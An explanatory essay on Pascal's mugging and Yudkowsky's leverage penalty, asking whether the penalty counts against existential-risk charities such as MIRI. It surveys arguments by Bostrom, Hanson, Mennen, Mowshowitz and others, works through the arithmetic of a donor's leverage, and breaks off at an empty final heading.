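# Does the leverage penalty apply to existential-risk charities?

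## What is an existential-risk charity, and what has it to do with Pascal's mugging?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Examples include an engineered plague that leaves no survivors and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the concept in the early 2000s, and writers often shorten the term to "x-risk". An existential-risk charity raises money to reduce these risks.

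The existential-risk charity that people have argued over most is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its present name in 2013. By MIRI's own account, it first aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within three years, Yudkowsky came to see aligning such an AI with human values as a problem, and the institute turned to research on it. By 2020 its leaders doubted that the research would succeed in time. They now focus on warning the public and governments, and they call for a complete stop to AI development until somebody has solved the alignment problem. In an appeal for $6 million, MIRI (2025) described two teams doing this work, one on communications and one on governance.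 It later reported $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching money from a larger fund.

Other charities in the field work only partly on AI, or not at all. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, or ALLFED, works on ways to keep people fed after a catastrophe that wrecks the world's food system. Its fundraising appeal lists projects such as trials of crops for a nuclear winter and plans for supplying water without an electricity grid, with items as small as $30,000. The Future of Life Institute does policy research, public communication and grantmaking on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Donors who would rather not choose among such groups can give to a pooled fund, such as Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund*, which mostly follows the recommendations of professional grantmakers.

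### Expected value and evidence

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one health programme is certain to save 50 lives, while another has a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 and will otherwise save nobody. The second has an expected value of 100 lives, so a donor who maximises expected value will choose it even though it will probably fail.

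Those probabilities have to change as evidence comes in. A hypothesis's prior is the probability you give it before considering the evidence. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a bag holds 1,048,576 coins, all fair except one, which has heads on both sides. You draw a coin without inspecting it, so the prior odds are about a million to one against its being the two-headed coin. You flip it and it lands heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1, which is one *bit* of evidence. Each further head doubles the odds again. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, twenty heads in a row bring the odds to about even, and ten more bring them to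 about a thousand to one in favour. All thirty flips take a couple of minutes. A prior of a million to one against is therefore much easier to overcome than it sounds, provided the evidence would seldom turn up if the hypothesis were false.

### The size of the future

The best-known case for existential-risk charities starts from the number of people who could live in the future. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, the supercluster would hold 10²³ at any one time, and every second of delay in settling it would lose about 10¹⁴ potential lives. If the inhabitants were minds running on computers, the loss would be nearer 10²⁹ lives a second. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space sooner, because a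 delay of a few decades loses only a small fraction of a future that could last billions of years, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Ten years later, in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom estimated how many lives there could be in the future. In his most cautious estimate, nobody ever leaves Earth, and a billion people live at a time for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. His largest estimate assumes travel between the stars and human minds emulated on computers, and comes to 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes a passage in which Bostrom gives the larger estimate "a mere 1% chance of being correct" and continues the multiplication, because a factor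 of a hundred hardly matters at that scale.

Suppose that a billion dollars of work lowers the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million. Using the cautious figure of 10¹⁶ lives, that work saves 100 million lives in expectation. If a good health charity can save a life for $5,000, the same billion dollars spent there saves 200,000, which is one five-hundredth as many. The two would be equal if the work on extinction cut the risk by only 1 in 50 billion. With 10⁵² lives, discounted to 1%, the break-even point drops to about 1 in 5 × 10⁴⁴, a chance too small for anyone to distinguish from zero with the evidence we have about charities.

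People dispute several steps in the argument. It treats a life that never begins as a loss equal to a death, and it gives a life a billion years away the same weight as one today. It also assumes that if humanity survives the present danger, it will go on to enjoy most of that future. Bostrom also drew the stronger conclusion that altruists who are impartial between times should make reducing existential risk their overriding aim. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, also takes a long-term view but argues against that conclusion, on the grounds that many interventions can shape the distant future in other ways.

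### The two muggers

Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's mugging" in a 2007 blog post of the same title. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if you refuse.

The arrows are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 means 3 to the power of 3³, which is 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below it. The fourth arrow repeats that operation, and the result is too large to convey by comparison with atoms or galaxies.

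Even if the stranger is almost certainly lying, that may not be reason enough to refuse to pay. On a standard formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis's prior halves with every bit of information needed to specify it; this is the complexity penalty. The stranger's story has a minute prior because it needs an outer world, an extremely powerful computer and some reason for its owner to be begging in the street. But the number of victims adds almost nothing to the length of the description, because "3↑↑↑↑3" is six characters long. Yudkowsky asks the reader to write a decimal point, then enough zeros to fill the Bible, then a 1, and to multiply that fraction by 3↑↑↑↑3. The product is still roughly 3↑↑↑↑3, so the expected number of victims far outweighs the loss of five dollars.

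The possibility that paying might *cause* the deaths does little to solve the problem. The two chances would have to match to an absurd number of decimal places, and the stranger's making this threat rather than the reverse is already a little evidence for one of them. Yudkowsky did not think that anyone should pay, but he had no solution. He worried about an AI built to follow the formal rule exactly, because it would lack the human instinct that something had gone wrong with the calculation.

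*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retold the case as a three-page dialogue for philosophers. The victim is Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that one should bet on God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite stake. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, by promising to return the next day with ten times the money. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the promise to 2,000 times. Pascal still declines, answering that 1 in 1,000 might be right for 100 livres but that the chance of getting 20,000 is much lower.

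Then the mugger claims to have magic powers. This time Pascal names a single probability, 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶), that the man has the powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days in exchange. The expected gain is 100 happy days for the loss of one, and Pascal, who sees no flaw in the mathematics, hands over the wallet. When the mugger promised money, Pascal had lowered the probability as the promise grew, but this time he fixed it in advance. The leverage penalty is a proposed rule that lowers the prior of a hypothesis in proportion to how much life it would let you affect. It would in effect hold Pascal to the approach he took with money.

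The size of the numbers affects the arithmetic more than whether the mugger makes a threat, as Yudkowsky's does, or an offer, as Bostrom's does. Bostrom's mugger offers 10¹⁸ happy days. That number is slightly less than 2⁶⁰, so any story that needs 60 bits to specify has a prior below 1 in 10¹⁸, and Pascal could have turned the offer down by being a few hundred times more sceptical. No ordinary increase in scepticism helps against 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky later objected to Bostrom's version because he had meant payoffs that outgrow any complexity penalty, and a payoff of 10¹⁸ happy days does not. Bostrom's Pascal is vulnerable largely because he values outcomes without an upper limit and rejects both risk aversion and any discount for time. The estimates of humanity's future, 10¹⁶ or 10⁵² lives, are roughly on Bostrom's scale and far below Yudkowsky's.

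### Why critics compare the charity to the mugger

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews came away worried from a conference at Google of effective altruists, people who use evidence and calculation to look for the ways of doing the most good. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), a blog post that reprints parts of his article, includes the answer he commonly got when he questioned the attention going to AI, which was that even a very small chance of lowering the danger does more good than work on global poverty, because 10⁵² future people are at stake. Matthews replied that this reasoning could defend just about anything, and gave the example of a wizard who asks for ten dollars to cast a spell against extinction. He also doubted that anyone understood the risks well enough to distinguish a tiny reduction from one many orders of magnitude smaller, although the argument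 depends on that difference.

The closest likeness to an existential-risk charity's appeal is in the philosopher Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), which presents a version of the mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. He explains that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will kill everyone, and that the brewery also makes vaccines but is £2 short on its electricity bill. Pascal gives the plague a chance of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, for a combined chance of one in a quadrillion. The stranger then cites Bostrom's cautious estimate of ten quadrillion future lives on Earth, which means that buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

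Pascal objects that humanity will very probably go extinct later anyway, and puts the chance at 99%. That leaves a tenth of a life, or some 2,000 days (the dialogue says 200, an arithmetic error), which is still worth much more than a pint. The stranger then argues that every action has some tiny effect on the risk of extinction. Even Pascal's choice of grocery shop matters, since on one of the routes he might crash into a diplomat who is about to settle a peace treaty. These effects will hardly ever cancel exactly, so they will outweigh all his ordinary reasons for acting. Balfour's dialogue is harder to dismiss than the versions set in an alleyway because existential-risk researchers seriously propose the large number it uses.

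Yudkowsky, whose own institute was among the charities under attack, thought many such comparisons rested on a mistake, which he described in a 2009 post, *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*. He argued that Pascal's original wager fails because the probability is minute and other possible gods, no less likely, would punish the same bet, not because the payoff is large. Yet he kept meeting people who heard of a large payoff and rejected the idea without considering its probability. His example was cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Told that it could bring a thousand more years of life, a listener notices that such a payoff would justify the attempt even at tiny odds, then assumes the odds *are* tiny and dismisses the idea without examining them. By 2013 Yudkowsky regretted having invented the phrase "Pascal's mugging", since people were using it for the feeling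 of being mugged that comes with any high-stakes appeal, whatever its probability.

The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a reference page for effective altruists, makes the same complaint and compares work on existential risk to voting: one ballot seldom decides an election, yet hardly anyone thinks voters are victims of Pascal's mugging. Some people in the field think the danger itself is very high. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that MIRI's president thinks it more likely than not that humanity has under ten years left. Such a high estimate contradicts the idea that high stakes must come with a remote danger. But a donor has to multiply the stakes by the chance that one donation, or one charity, makes the difference, and the estimate doesn't give that chance. The dispute continues in *AI risk is not a Pascal’s wager*, a post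 on the same forum, which is as critical of people who would stake everything on a one-in-a-sextillion chance as of those who cite that reasoning to dismiss all work on existential risk.

Even if the chances turn out to be respectable, refusing the mugger on principle may require a rule that might also count against the charity. Calling his story unlikely isn't enough, because he can always name a larger number of lives. The rule has to make his claim less probable as the number of lives he says depend on you grows. Such a rule wouldn't apply only to muggers or claims of magic. A charity whose supporters hold that 10⁵² lives may depend on what a few donors do now has, on the face of it, described exactly the kind of position that the rule makes improbable.

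## What is the leverage penalty, and why would anyone adopt it?

The complexity penalty, which halves the prior for every bit, can outweigh much larger offers than the 10¹⁸ happy days of Bostrom's mugger. Suppose the stranger offers to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰) for five dollars. A story that takes more than about 332 bits to specify has a prior below 1 in a googol, and his story probably takes more than that, though it sounds simple. Yudkowsky compares it with Thor as an explanation of lightning. The name is short, but a program that simulated Thor's mind would be far longer than one that computed Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. If the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹ and the offer is worth about 10⁻²⁰¹ lives in expectation, which is too little to justify paying five dollars.

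Now he raises the offer to a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol. This adds one exponent to the story, which might take another 20 bits to describe, so the prior falls to about 10⁻³⁰⁷. The payoff has gone from a number with a hundred zeros to a number with a googol of them, and taking 307 zeros off a googolplex makes no practical difference. To bring the expected number of lives below one, the story would have to take more than three googol bits to describe, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

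The problem arises even without a mugger, because an agent has to sum over every hypothesis it can't rule out to find an action's expected value. Such a sum works well for ordinary predictions, because no hypothesis can give an event a probability above 1, so longer and longer hypotheses contribute less and less. But payoffs have no upper limit. Suppose each hypothesis in a series is 20 bits longer than the last and has another exponent in its payoff. At each step the probability falls by a factor of about a million, while the payoff goes from a googol to a googolplex to 10 to the power of a googolplex. The terms keep growing, so the sum never converges, and paying the mugger, refusing him and going to work all have undefined expected values. Peter de Blanc, who had discussed the puzzle with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that in a formal setting of this kind expected utilities converge only if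 there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. Many people take that as a reason to accept such a limit. Anyone who wants each extra life to count as much as the last has to change the probabilities instead.

Some obvious changes don't work. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky considered a lower prior for hypotheses that need a great deal of computing time or memory. That would make the mugger's simulated victims improbable, but it would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, which takes far less computing. One of his readers later proposed that the answer follows from the rule that probabilities sum to 1, because the total would be infinite if the chance of there being N people were 1/N or more for every large N. That is true, but it doesn't limit the probability of any *particular* N. The complexity penalty's probabilities also sum to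 1, yet it gives 3↑↑↑3 far more weight than nearly all the numbers around it because 3↑↑↑3 has a short description.

### Hanson's suggestion

Some commenters on the 2007 post had been discussing a low prior for states of the world in which huge numbers of people get hurt. Robin Hanson, an economist who then wrote for the same blog as Yudkowsky, suggested in a comment that it was more promising to assume that such states have little correlation with what any random person claims to be able to bring about. Yudkowsky grasped the point only when another commenter, Michael Vassar, remarked that it was easy to prove, because 3↑↑↑↑3 people can't all have sole control over one another's existence.

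In a universe of a million people where exactly one person decides whether all the others live, a randomly chosen person has a one-in-a-million chance of being the decider. In a universe of a googolplex people, the chance is one in a googolplex. Hanson proposes that you should give yourself the same chance before considering any evidence about who you are. On this view, universes with a googolplex inhabitants may be quite probable, but your prior chance of being the one person they all depend on shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of people.

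The mugger might add that you differ from his victims because they know they are powerless and you don't. Yudkowsky answered that in any world where people hold and use such powers, nearly all the minds are still affected by those powers rather than holding them.

In 2013 Yudkowsky named the idea the "leverage penalty" and gave it a more careful form, which allows for shared responsibility. In this version, someone counts as solely responsible for an event only if the chain of causes runs through no more than ten people's decisions, so at most ten people can be solely responsible for it. A decision counts as settling a person's fate only if at most ten decisions of that size affect how the person's life turns out. Then no more than 10 × 10 = 100 people can be solely responsible for any one person's fate. In a population of N people, there are at most 100N pairings of a person with someone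 responsible for that person's fate. Anyone responsible for X people accounts for X of those pairings, so at most 100N/X people, or a fraction 100/X of the population, can be in that position. In a world of a million people, for instance, no more than 1% could each be responsible for the fate of 10,000. The tens are arbitrary and hardly matter, since with any other fixed numbers the maximum fraction would still be inversely proportional to X and independent of the population's size.

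The counting is hard to dispute for a finite population. Moving from a fraction of the population to a probability about *yourself* takes a further step, and philosophers disagree about how to treat your own identity as a random draw. In simple cases the step seems sensible. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined an infallible oracle saying there was a 7 in a billion chance that aliens would descend within a year and appoint a random human as Overlord of Earth. Your own chance of becoming Overlord would then be one in a quintillion (10¹⁸), because the aliens have 7 billion people to choose from. The reader saw the leverage penalty as the same calculation with more people in the draw, and thought it was a mistake to leave it out.

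### How the payoff cancels

Suppose the mugger says that X lives depend on your five dollars. Under the penalty, his claim starts with a probability of about 1/X. You then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of L, which raises the probability to about L/X, as long as the result is still small. Multiplying by the payoff gives an expected value of about (L/X) × X = L lives, which doesn't depend on the number he named.

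Yudkowsky's example is a mugger who asks for five dollars to save 3↑↑↑3 people and, when you refuse, tears open the sky. This morning you would have put the chance of seeing that below one in a billion, so you count it as evidence of at least a billion to one for his claim. This raises the probability of his claim from 1 in 3↑↑↑3 to a billion in 3↑↑↑3, which makes the expected benefit of paying a billion lives. He could increase that benefit with better evidence, but offering to save 3↑↑↑4 people instead would leave it unchanged.

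With no evidence, L is 1 and the offer is worth one life. That value is still far too high, since saving a life for five dollars would be an extraordinary bargain. In another of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the customer accepts a probability of exactly 1 in 3↑↑↑3, then asks the mugger to save one five-hundredth as many people for a penny. The mugger agrees. Dividing the number of people by 500 makes the claim 500 times as probable, so the customer still expects to save one life, but now for a penny.

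For this reason Yudkowsky wanted both the complexity penalty and the leverage penalty. If the mugger's story takes 100 bits to specify, the unsupported offer is worth about 10⁻³⁰ lives, which is worth less than a penny. Using both penalties also keeps the sum over hypotheses finite. With the leverage penalty alone, the possibility of saving N people contributes (1/N) × N = 1 for every N, and 1 + 1 + 1 + … is infinite. With both, a hypothesis of K bits contributes 2⁻ᴷ, whatever its payoff, and in the standard formal version those contributions add up to no more than 1. The complexity penalty also makes the mugger's display in the sky less persuasive than Yudkowsky's figure of a billion lives suggests. If the story takes 100 bits, evidence of a billion to one raises the expected benefit to only about 10⁻²¹ lives, so you would need still stronger evidence before paying him.

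Yudkowsky then asked whether any single reality could have the frequencies that this double penalty implies. His closest attempt used the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematically possible universe exists. Each universe would have a fixed amount of reality, larger for simpler universes, which would be divided among its parts. Someone in a universe with 3↑↑↑3 parts would get only 1/3↑↑↑3 of that universe's amount. Yudkowsky called this quantity "magical reality fluid", choosing a silly name so that he wouldn't mistake his confusion for a theory.

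### Pascal's Muggle

A prior of one in a googolplex is very hard to shift. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a character he called Pascal's Muggle. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives if the Muggle gives him five dollars, and the Muggle declines because it is so unlikely that any one person could do that much good. The Muggle still refuses after the mugger's clothes turn into black robes with galaxies twinkling inside them and a gap opens in the sky, where a giant image of the mugger points to a green button that will save everyone.

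The Muggle refuses because no human being could take in enough evidence to overcome the prior. A hundred coin flips can overcome a prior of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, but a prior of one in a googolplex needs about three googol bits of evidence. Yudkowsky put the largest likelihood ratio that a lifetime of experience could provide at 10 to the power of 10²⁶, and thought even that absurdly generous. Long before the evidence was strong enough, it would be more probable that the Muggle's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced the whole scene. So the Muggle can accept that the stranger has power over the universe, but can never accept that he will save a googolplex people for five dollars.

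A few days later, a colleague at the Muggle's physics institute presents a theory of dark energy whose simple equations fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. The Muggle works out that, if the equations are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy for computation and create about a googolplex people. Everybody now on Earth would then have enormous leverage, since a war that wiped us out would prevent all those lives. Under the leverage penalty, the prior probability of that is about one in a googolplex, so the Muggle concludes that the equations must be wrong. This damages the case for the penalty more than the scene in the alley, where most readers want the Muggle to refuse anyway, because here a scientist rejects good physics over what it would imply about humanity's importance.

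Updating on the evidence is part of an answer. Someone who follows the penalty and multiplies correctly does react to the torn sky, by handing over the five dollars. The physicist would likewise take more care to avoid extinction as the evidence for her equations improved. But their beliefs hardly change. The person paying the mugger still thinks the chance that it will do any good is only about a billion in 3↑↑↑3, and Yudkowsky admitted that this made him nervous.

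Hanson's reasoning also allows the physicist to accept her equations. The penalty applies to the claim that she is one of the few people on whom the googolplex lives depend, and the equations could be true even if she isn't. She might conclude that nearly everyone with experiences like hers is hallucinating or otherwise mistaken about where they are. Yudkowsky said coherence requires that if you think you have leverage over X lives, you also think your experiences are rare enough to pick out somebody in that position. Nobody's experiences could be distinctive enough for a googolplex lives. They could be for Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² future lives, because a prior of 1 in 10⁵² takes only about 173 bits of evidence to overcome.

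Yudkowsky's preferred response to the torn sky was to stop trusting the prior. Faced with strong evidence for something he had thought almost impossible, he would conclude that he had probably miscalculated its improbability and rethink the question from the beginning. He defended this by comparison with mathematics, where you might give a theorem a 50% chance and then raise that to 90% after seeing a lemma that makes it obvious, because you hadn't worked out all the consequences of your axioms. The mugger in his dialogue replies that if seeing the sky open would persuade you, then *imagining* it should already tell you that your present probability is too low. Yudkowsky answered that only the real event would count. He conceded that this was logically incoherent, but thought it acceptable in a mind with limited computing power.

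### Paperclips, pigs and bystanders

Hanson's argument counts people, so a mugger can try to get round it by offering something else. He might promise you alone 3↑↑↑3 years of happiness, or threaten to strap you into an indestructible spaceship for as long. He might offer 3↑↑↑↑3 paperclips to an AI that cares only about paperclips. One commenter in 2007 replaced the human victims with an even larger number of pigs on a factory farm outside the universe. You could hardly have turned out to be a paperclip, so the argument that you are unlikely to be the one in charge no longer seems to apply.

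The best reply is to count moments or physical events instead of people. A life of 3↑↑↑3 years contains at least that many moments, and you spend almost none of them standing in an alley deciding whether the rest will happen. A single, enormously intense pleasure would need an enormous brain, with a correspondingly large number of physical events inside it. Yudkowsky allowed for this by restating the argument using a causal graph, a diagram in which each node is an event and the arrows show which events influence which. In a finite graph, a randomly chosen node has at most about a 100/X chance of being in a unique position to affect X others. This version also covers the paperclips, but it is much less intuitive, because you have to treat yourself as a random event instead of a random person. The reader who had thought the penalty obvious in the case of the alien Overlord was unsure whether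 the same argument justified it here. This gap in the argument matters for AIs that value strange things, but much less for charities, whose case rests on the number of people.

Someone who overhears the mugger has no leverage, and so seems to have no reason to apply the penalty. Another commenter asked whether bystanders could then reasonably believe the mugger while you, with the same evidence, could not, and whether the story would become 3↑↑↑3 times less likely as soon as one of them stepped forward to pay.

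The commenter answered with a lottery example, simplified here with smaller numbers. On a planet of a trillion people, Catherine holds the one winning ticket. An official asks for her identity card so that he can pay her. But pranksters dressed as lottery officials have been stealing identity cards all day, and they have visited a million people. Only about one visit in a million is genuine, so Catherine should expect to lose her card, and a neighbour watching from across the road should expect the same. The offer in the alley should also be judged by how often such offers are genuine. Being near the person on whom 3↑↑↑3 lives depend is almost as rare as being that person. Fifty onlookers would raise the chance from 1/X to 50/X, and eight billion television viewers would raise it to 8 billion/X, but both chances are still negligible when X is 3↑↑↑3.

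### Mennen and Mowshowitz

In a 2017 post on the discussion site LessWrong, Alex Mennen made a longer case against the penalty. Mennen disputed the assumption that makes it necessary, that saving n lives is always exactly n times as good as saving one. According to Mennen, people refuse the mugger because they don't value lives that way at astronomical scales, and they invent the tiny probability afterwards.

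As evidence, Mennen asked what you would think if the sky did open. Perhaps you would then give the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling the truth. If you now give the sky a 1 in a trillion chance of opening like that, your present probability for his claim must be at least 1 in 10¹⁵, which is far higher than 1 in 3↑↑↑3. Or suppose that, with the sky still open, he says his story implies some other surprising fact, and a third party offers you good odds on that fact. You would be tempted to bet. Somebody who really gave the story a probability of 1 in 3↑↑↑3, or even a billion times that, would ignore what the mugger said when deciding whether to bet. This is a strong argument that hardly anyone's beliefs fit the leverage penalty, though it doesn't show that they shouldn't.

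Mennen had a separate argument for that, based on policies. Suppose there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of you. A being with power over the simulation approaches one copy, offers no proof, and will kill all the others if that copy refuses to pay. None of the others has a similar experience. When choosing a policy for all the copies, it doesn't matter how unlikely he is to approach you in particular, because a policy of paying saves everyone. The whole story is improbable, but its probability needn't be anywhere near as small as 1 in 3↑↑↑3.

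Commenters pointed out that there might equally be 3↑↑↑3 copies of you in a world with no such beings, where one copy in ten billion meets an ordinary liar. A policy of paying would cost five dollars each time. The losses grow with the number of copies just as the gains do, so the number cancels, and paying is worthwhile only if genuine offers are common enough. This is the leverage penalty again, derived this time from a choice of policy.

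Mennen accepted the correction in *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* and extended the argument. There might be N² copies of you, where N is 3↑↑↑3, and N of them might meet a genuine Matrix Lord with power over N others. If you include that possibility, you should pay. But there might also be N² copies who meet only liars, in which case you shouldn't, or N³ copies and N² Matrix Lords, in which case you should again. Mennen compared the result to 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which comes to 0 or 1 depending on where you stop and so has no value. Hanson's argument doesn't guarantee that the expected number of people is finite, and unless it is, the sums don't converge.

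The double penalty escapes this problem if something like Yudkowsky's reality fluid exists, because a universe with more inhabitants then has no more reality to divide among them. Mennen granted that the strongest objection to counting lives in proportion would then fail, but saw no good reason to believe that such a thing exists. The problem is probably the most serious gap in the penalty as a general rule. But it only affects whether the penalty works for every possible payoff, so a donor considering a future of known, finite size can ignore it.

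Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and former trader, rejected the penalty for another reason. He would refuse to pay the mugger, even though he thought the story was much more likely to be true than five in a googolplex. He considered the penalty a crude hack by people who treated their values as fixed and so adjusted their probabilities until the answer came out right. He thought their mistake was in how they made the decision. If you pay strangers for naming large numbers, more strangers will come and name them. Muggers carry guns because people hand over money to guns, and they would carry bananas if bananas worked. Once the sky has opened, paying is safe, because no fraudster could stage that for less than five dollars.

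The objection is that the money you would lose to a lifetime of fraudsters is trivial beside even a minute chance of saving a googolplex people, so a person who counts every life equally should keep paying. Mowshowitz replied that your choice is linked to those of similar people in all the other worlds, including the ones you might save, and that they can't all be in a position to save a googolplex lives. He noticed that this came close to bringing the penalty back. His practical advice is easier to distinguish from the penalty. He thought a number you can check, such as 20,000 birds rather than 2,000, should influence you far more than one somebody picked for a pamphlet. He also thought a larger estimated impact should still make you more excited about an opportunity, even though apparent leverage calls for a discount. Under a strict leverage penalty, the size of the estimate would make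 no difference.

### Doubts about the rule itself

Steven Kaas pointed out that Hanson's argument depends on conditions nobody can be certain of, including a theory of how to reason about your own place among all observers. Even slight doubt about them makes the mugger's argument work again. Suppose you are 99.9999% sure that the penalty is correct. That leaves one chance in a million that only the complexity penalty applies, under which a googolplex lives had a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁷. The combined chance is 10⁻³¹³, and a googolplex multiplied by that is still, for practical purposes, a googolplex.

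In a related challenge, Yudkowsky's mugger asks whether a fallible human could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong only once. Yudkowsky agrees that he couldn't, but says he can't use his fallibility to raise the probability of whichever statement somebody happens to mention, because if he did so for all of them the total would exceed 1. Mennen replied that a human can consider far fewer than 10 to the power of 10²⁶ hypotheses, so the need to sum to 1 never forces anyone to assign a probability as low as 1 in 3↑↑↑3. That seems right. The remaining defence is to apply the penalty to your whole state of belief, including your doubts about the penalty, since otherwise the sums won't converge. This is consistent, but it amounts to forbidding doubt about the rule because of the consequences of doubting it.

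Kaas's point has a milder consequence at smaller scales. A donor who is 99% sure of the penalty, and who weights both possibilities by their probability, still assigns a charity at least 1% of the expected value it would have without the penalty. When the claimed benefit is 10⁵² lives, a 99% reduction changes very little.

This invites the complaint that the prior was chosen for its convenient results. One critic of Yudkowsky's proposal argued that you may revise your account of what you value if it leads you to act badly, because it is meant to express your preferences, but you shouldn't adjust a probability, which is meant to match the world, to avoid an awkward decision. Others called the penalty a patch over two theories that don't fit together, and thought it alarming to build a patch into a powerful AI. Yudkowsky himself called the proposal weak and the problem wide open, and he worried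 that the rule might have crazy implications elsewhere, but he kept it because he knew of nothing better. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, also argues for a prior that falls in proportion to the payoff. It divides the mugging into two problems, a flaw in how the agent forms its beliefs and the question of what to do about improbable events with large payoffs.

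The complaint is fair about the parts of the rule that people added to make the sums converge, such as the extension to paperclips and the ban on doubting the rule. Hanson's counting argument doesn't depend on those parts. In a finite population, few people can each control the fate of a great many others, and this would be true even if nobody had thought of Pascal's mugging. But the argument supports only a low starting probability, which evidence can raise like any other.

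## How much of a donor's leverage comes simply from living on Earth now?

Suppose a donor gives to a charity that turns out to prevent human extinction, and humanity's descendants go on to settle the galaxies. Under the leverage penalty, the prior probability of being that donor is absurdly small. In *Pascal’s Muggle* (2013), the post that gave the penalty its name, Yudkowsky replied that nearly all of this improbability comes from something nobody doubts, which is that the donor is an early inhabitant of Earth. His reply has six steps:

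1. If the universe is as it appears, about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life depend on roughly 10¹¹ (100 billion) Earthlings, the humans who live on Earth before any spread into space.
2. Under the leverage penalty, the prior probability of being one of those Earthlings is about 10⁻⁶⁸.
3. Overcoming a prior that low takes about 226 bits of evidence.
4. Ordinary experience supplies that much, because hardly anyone except an Earthling has experiences like yours.
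5. Being one of perhaps 10⁴ major contributors to a project that saves this future is less likely again by a factor of 10⁷, which is about 23 bits.
6. So anyone who rejects the donor's leverage as too improbable should, by the same standard, refuse to believe that they are an Earthling.

### The sums

The figure of 10⁸⁰ is very loose. Yudkowsky took the number of atoms in the galaxies that humanity could reach, skipped the intermediate calculations, and used the same number for the centuries of life those atoms might support. That is 10²⁸ times Bostrom's largest estimate, 10⁵² lives. A larger future lowers the prior, so an overestimate makes step 4 harder to defend.

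The prior comes from the same counting argument as before, which limited the fraction of people responsible for X others to 10 × 10 divided by X. The first ten was the number of people who could share the responsibility. Here all the Earthlings share it, so 10¹¹ replaces that ten and the limit becomes 10¹² divided by 10⁸⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁸. Dividing the number of Earthlings by the number of life-centuries gives 10⁻⁶⁹, a difference of about three bits. Since 2²²⁶ is about 10⁶⁸, 226 bits of evidence would bring the odds to even.

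Major contributors make up about 10⁴ of the 10¹¹ Earthlings, or one in ten million. Multiplying this by the 10⁻⁶⁸ probability of being an Earthling gives 10⁻⁷⁵, or 249 bits. Being an Earthling accounts for 226 of those bits, about nine tenths. The 10⁴ is a guess, but it hardly affects the result. Being a major contributor accounts for 23 bits, and would account for 33 if there were only ten contributors or 17 if there were a million.

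The 23 bits come from comparing 10⁴ contributors with the 10¹¹ people who have ever lived on Earth. Among the 8 billion people alive today, 10⁴ contributors are one in 800,000, or about 20 bits. The other three or four bits come from living now rather than earlier, which is as easy to establish as living on Earth.

The split depends heavily on how large the future could be. The table repeats the calculation for Bostrom's two estimates.

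| Life at stake | Prior for being an Earthling | Bits for being an Earthling | Bits for being a major contributor | Earthling's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ lives (Bostrom's cautious estimate) | 10⁻⁴ | 13 | 23 | 36% |
| 10⁵² lives (Bostrom's largest estimate) | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 133 | 23 | 85% |
| 10⁸⁰ life-centuries (Yudkowsky) | 10⁻⁶⁸ | 226 | 23 | 91% |

The cautious estimate assumes that nobody ever leaves Earth, so "Earthling" has to mean one of the first 10¹¹ people. Most of the improbability then comes from being a major contributor. The stranger in Balfour's pub used this estimate, so a donor persuaded by his version of the argument can't reply that nearly all the improbability comes from living early. But the total improbability is only 36 bits, and the penalty was never much of an obstacle.

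The shares can also mislead, because each bit represents a doubling of the odds. The last tenth of the bits still represents odds of ten million to one. Unless something overcame those odds, removing the other nine tenths would help the donor little.

### Evidence from looking around the room

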